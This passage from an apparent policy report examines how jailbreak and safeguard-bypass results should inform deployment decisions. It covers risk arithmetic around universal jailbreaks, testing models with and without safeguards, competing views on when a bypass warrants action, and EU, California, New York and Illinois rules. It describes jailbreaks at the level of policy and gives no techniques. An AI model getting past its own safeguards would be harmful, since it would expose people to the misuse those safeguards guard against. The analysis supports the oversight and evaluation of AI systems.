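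The same arithmetic shows why universal jailbreaks are important. A red-teamer who spent 60 days finding one, and then got all the answers freely, would also need 90 days. But if the red-teamer published it, everyone else would need only 30 days, and successes would rise from one a year to five.

Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the developer keep testing after release. Red-teamers look for new jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as attackers would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month. That was fast enough in their simulation, where the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared.

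That result depends on the attack being slow, because the researchers count only attempts that take more than two weeks and leave faster harms as an open problem. This excludes some of the misuse that worries governments most. GAO's investigators got their attack plans within hours, and the criminal linked to ShinyHunters needed less than two days. A promise to repair safeguards within a month would have done little in either case.

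Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model and write that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can make each one conservative. One assumption is that the AI model affects risk only by saving time. A novice may be unable to do some steps without help, however long they spend, and then the "no model" row should be close to zero. Another is that the number of attempts stays fixed. The developer has to show separately that the AI model adds no serious risk by helping experts, who were the users in many of the misuse cases Anthropic has published.

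The main advantage of an explicit argument over a jailbreak score alone is that other people can see which assumption they disagree with. The Frontier Model Forum describes a suitable form of outside assessment, in which reviewers examine the whole argument from test results to the decision to deploy. It lists errors they should look for, including treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Reviewers can also point out, without finding a new jailbreak, that the developer's red team had less time than a patient attacker would.

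UK AISI hopes the method will let developers and governments set limits in advance. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that thresholds on measured safeguard strength would make deployment decisions more transparent. In the invented case above, a limit of one added success every two years would allow release if each answer took an extra day to get, but not if it took an extra half day. Both the limit and the time-cost curves would still depend heavily on expert judgement.

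### Measuring ability with and without safeguards

Clymer and colleagues' calculation requires a test of the unguarded model, because the developer has to know what the safeguards are preventing. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI argues for reporting results both with and without safeguards. The test without safeguards shows how bad a complete failure could be, and the test with them shows how hard it is to cause one.

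The article illustrates this with four models that are now old. It measures their chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough for them to answer, then rewrites the questions as openly dangerous requests to see how often the models comply.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
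| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The last three models did equally well on refusals, but o1 has considerably more knowledge than Gemini, so its safety depends more on its safeguards. A weight leak, or a jailbreak that worked on all three models, would be more serious for o1. Only the compliance test showed a difference between GPT-4o and o1.

The figures themselves are weak evidence about these models, because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of the ability to help with a weapon. The researchers also call their cut-offs for a worrying score arbitrary. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is a better demonstration because it included a version without safeguards.

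Testing without safeguards can also make a jailbreak test unnecessary. If the unguarded model can't help with an attack, its refusal rate on that subject hardly matters. For an open-weight model, the unguarded result is nearly all an assessor needs, since b is near 1 for anyone able to remove the safeguards. For a closed model that can give serious help, a developer should assume that a successful attacker gets nearly all of that help, in line with the advice of Zhu and colleagues on the jailbreak tax.

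### Treating any reliable bypass as a failure

People who agree on all these measurements can still disagree about what should make a developer or government act. One view is that if a model is dangerous without its safeguards, any reliable way past them is a safeguard failure, whether or not anyone has shown that the answers help attackers. The US administration came closest to this view in June 2026, when it restricted Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak before any evidence of uplift was public. But officials believed that the jailbreak unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, so they may not apply this view to every jailbreak.

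There is a good case for treating a reliable jailbreak as a serious risk before anyone has measured how much it helps an attacker. The developer has already decided that the model's abilities are too dangerous to offer freely, and a reliable bypass means that its main protection doesn't work. Testers can confirm a bypass in hours, while a trial that measures the help attackers get takes months and may be out of date by publication. The first person to report a jailbreak has also rarely explored everything it can do.

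UK AISI found a jailbreak for every model it tested. A rule that treated any jailbreak as grounds for withdrawing a model would remove every frontier model from the market or lead officials to enforce it selectively. It would also penalise developers with cautious safeguards, because those safeguards give researchers more to bypass.

### Waiting for evidence of uplift

Others hold that a bypass should lead to action only if it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's severity scale comes close to this view, since it gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak with no capability gain, whatever its other features. Moussouris made a similar argument about Fable 5. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber risk also depends on uplift, while OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High"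 threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

On this view, the downsides of acting matter, such as the extra harmless requests that Fable 5 blocked after its repair. If attackers can get the same help from another model, these downsides bring no gain in safety.

A trial like Active Site's can easily miss real uplift. If a rule required a statistically significant result, small or badly run studies would favour inaction, and developers would have little reason to fund better ones. Requiring proof of uplift for each jailbreak also allows the overall danger to grow in small steps as the baseline rises.

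### Using scores to compare developers

A third group uses test results mainly to compare companies and press them to improve. FAR.AI's leaderboard and Artificial Analysis' index rank models by their results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) instead compares eight developers by the outside testing they arrange before release.

Comparing models avoids some of the hardest measurement problems. A test can show that attackers broke one model dozens of times and another not at all, even if nobody knows the true rate of misuse. Rankings can also be more stable than absolute estimates, as they were in FAR.AI's test. A low rank gives a company a reason to fix its safeguards without anyone having to decide whether its model is too dangerous to sell.

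But a ranking can't show whether the best model is safe enough. In the invented example at the start of this section, a leaderboard of bypass rates would put the strong model far ahead, even though it adds 20 times as much harm. Companies may also improve their models most on the subjects and attacks in the test. A ranking is safest to use when the models have similar ability and some of the attacks are kept secret.

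### What would settle the disagreement

The first two views differ mainly over how often a reliable bypass of a dangerous model gives real uplift. If it does so nine times in ten, waiting for proof gains little and risks a lot, but if it does so only once in a hundred times, treating every bypass as an emergency is very wasteful. Researchers could estimate this rate by trying each reported jailbreak on tasks that weaker models can't do and recording the results.

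The cost of acting matters as much as the probability of harm. A measure that costs C and would prevent a harm of size L is worth taking when the probability of that harm is greater than C/L. If a jailbreak could lead to $10 billion of damage, a $200 million suspension is worthwhile when the probability is above 2%, and a $2 million repair is worthwhile when it is above 0.02%. Both thresholds are far below what would count as proof. But a jailbreak that could cause at most $100 million of damage would never justify the $200 million suspension.

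This favours graded responses over a single trigger. CNAS lists several, including repairing one jailbreak, changing the safeguards more widely, checking users' identities and, at the extreme, cutting off public access. It adds that governments can protect likely targets, for example by helping to secure computer systems that a jailbroken model might attack. A confirmed bypass of a dangerous model's safeguards is enough to justify an investigation and the milder measures. The more drastic ones require evidence about uplift, though a substantial probability of uplift should be enough when the possible harm is very large.

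### The European code of practice

The EU has the most detailed rules on outside testing. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers one way to meet their legal duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Developers who sign must use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the chapter names jailbreaking as an example. The more their case for release depends on the safeguards, the more thoroughly they must test them, taking into account whether anyone has already got past the safeguards and how likely they are to weaken. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each major type of risk, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe or an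 early search finds no suitable evaluator.

Several provisions address problems that make jailbreak results hard to interpret. Evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate. Developers must report the risk both with safeguards and with the model's abilities fully drawn out. They must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If Chu and colleagues' ten political questions had been such a test, at least four of any five questions sampled would not have clearly broken OpenAI's policy.

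The chapter suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra about 16 working days before its release, and to the repaired version about seven working days before. This suggests that 20 days would be a real change from current practice. It doesn't show a breach, because the 20-day figure is only an example and SecureBio's work may not have been the evaluation that the code requires.

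After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access and must not retaliate against those who follow certain rules. They normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 working days, but can impose a longer delay if publication would materially increase the risk. This is far more open than the confidentiality terms of the bounty programmes for chemical and biological risks, though those programmes may fall outside the provision.

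Under the code, a jailbreak is evidence that can trigger a reassessment. Developers must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. If a jailbreak seriously undermines the explanation, they must update their report. They have to restrict or withdraw the model only if they then find the risk unacceptable. The code sets no maximum jailbreak success rate, and developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could respond differently to the same result.

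### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California enacts major AI safety legislation for frontier AI developers* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that developers must also publish a report before deploying a frontier model. The report must state the role of any outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could say so. A jailbreak result is therefore evidence that a company may use in its assessment, and the law attaches no automatic consequence to it.

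According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack success rate can't show whether a model meets that definition without estimates for the other steps between a jailbreak and harm. Annual estimates of expected harm don't fit the definition well, because California's threshold for property damage applies to a single incident. A model could contribute to a thousand attacks a year that each cause $2 million in damage, for a total of $2 billion, without any single attack coming near the threshold.

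Illinois goes further on outside checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The legislature modelled the act on the California and New York laws (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

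*Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes the audits as covering companies' safety practices. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the jailbreak tests it had promised, and acted on the results, without attempting any jailbreaks. That would still be valuable, because outsiders currently have to take much of this on trust. But SecureBio saw models' refusal rates change within weeks, so a yearly audit is too infrequent to measure how robust a particular system is.

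### Developers' own thresholds

The strongest triggers are often in companies' own safety frameworks, and most of these concern what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical two-stage process. A developer first tests whether the model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Jailbreak results matter in the second stage, as evidence of whether the safeguards are good enough.

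Companies' policies vary widely in their details. Anterola and colleagues cite a review of 12 companies' policies by METR, an evaluation non-profit, in which nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities and nine gave conditions for halting deployment. In their July 2026 comparison, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for cyber risk but Anthropic had none. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had left the matter undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category, although the company continued to test for cyber abilities. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic therefore had no published cyber threshold that officials could have used to judge whether the jailbreak mattered.
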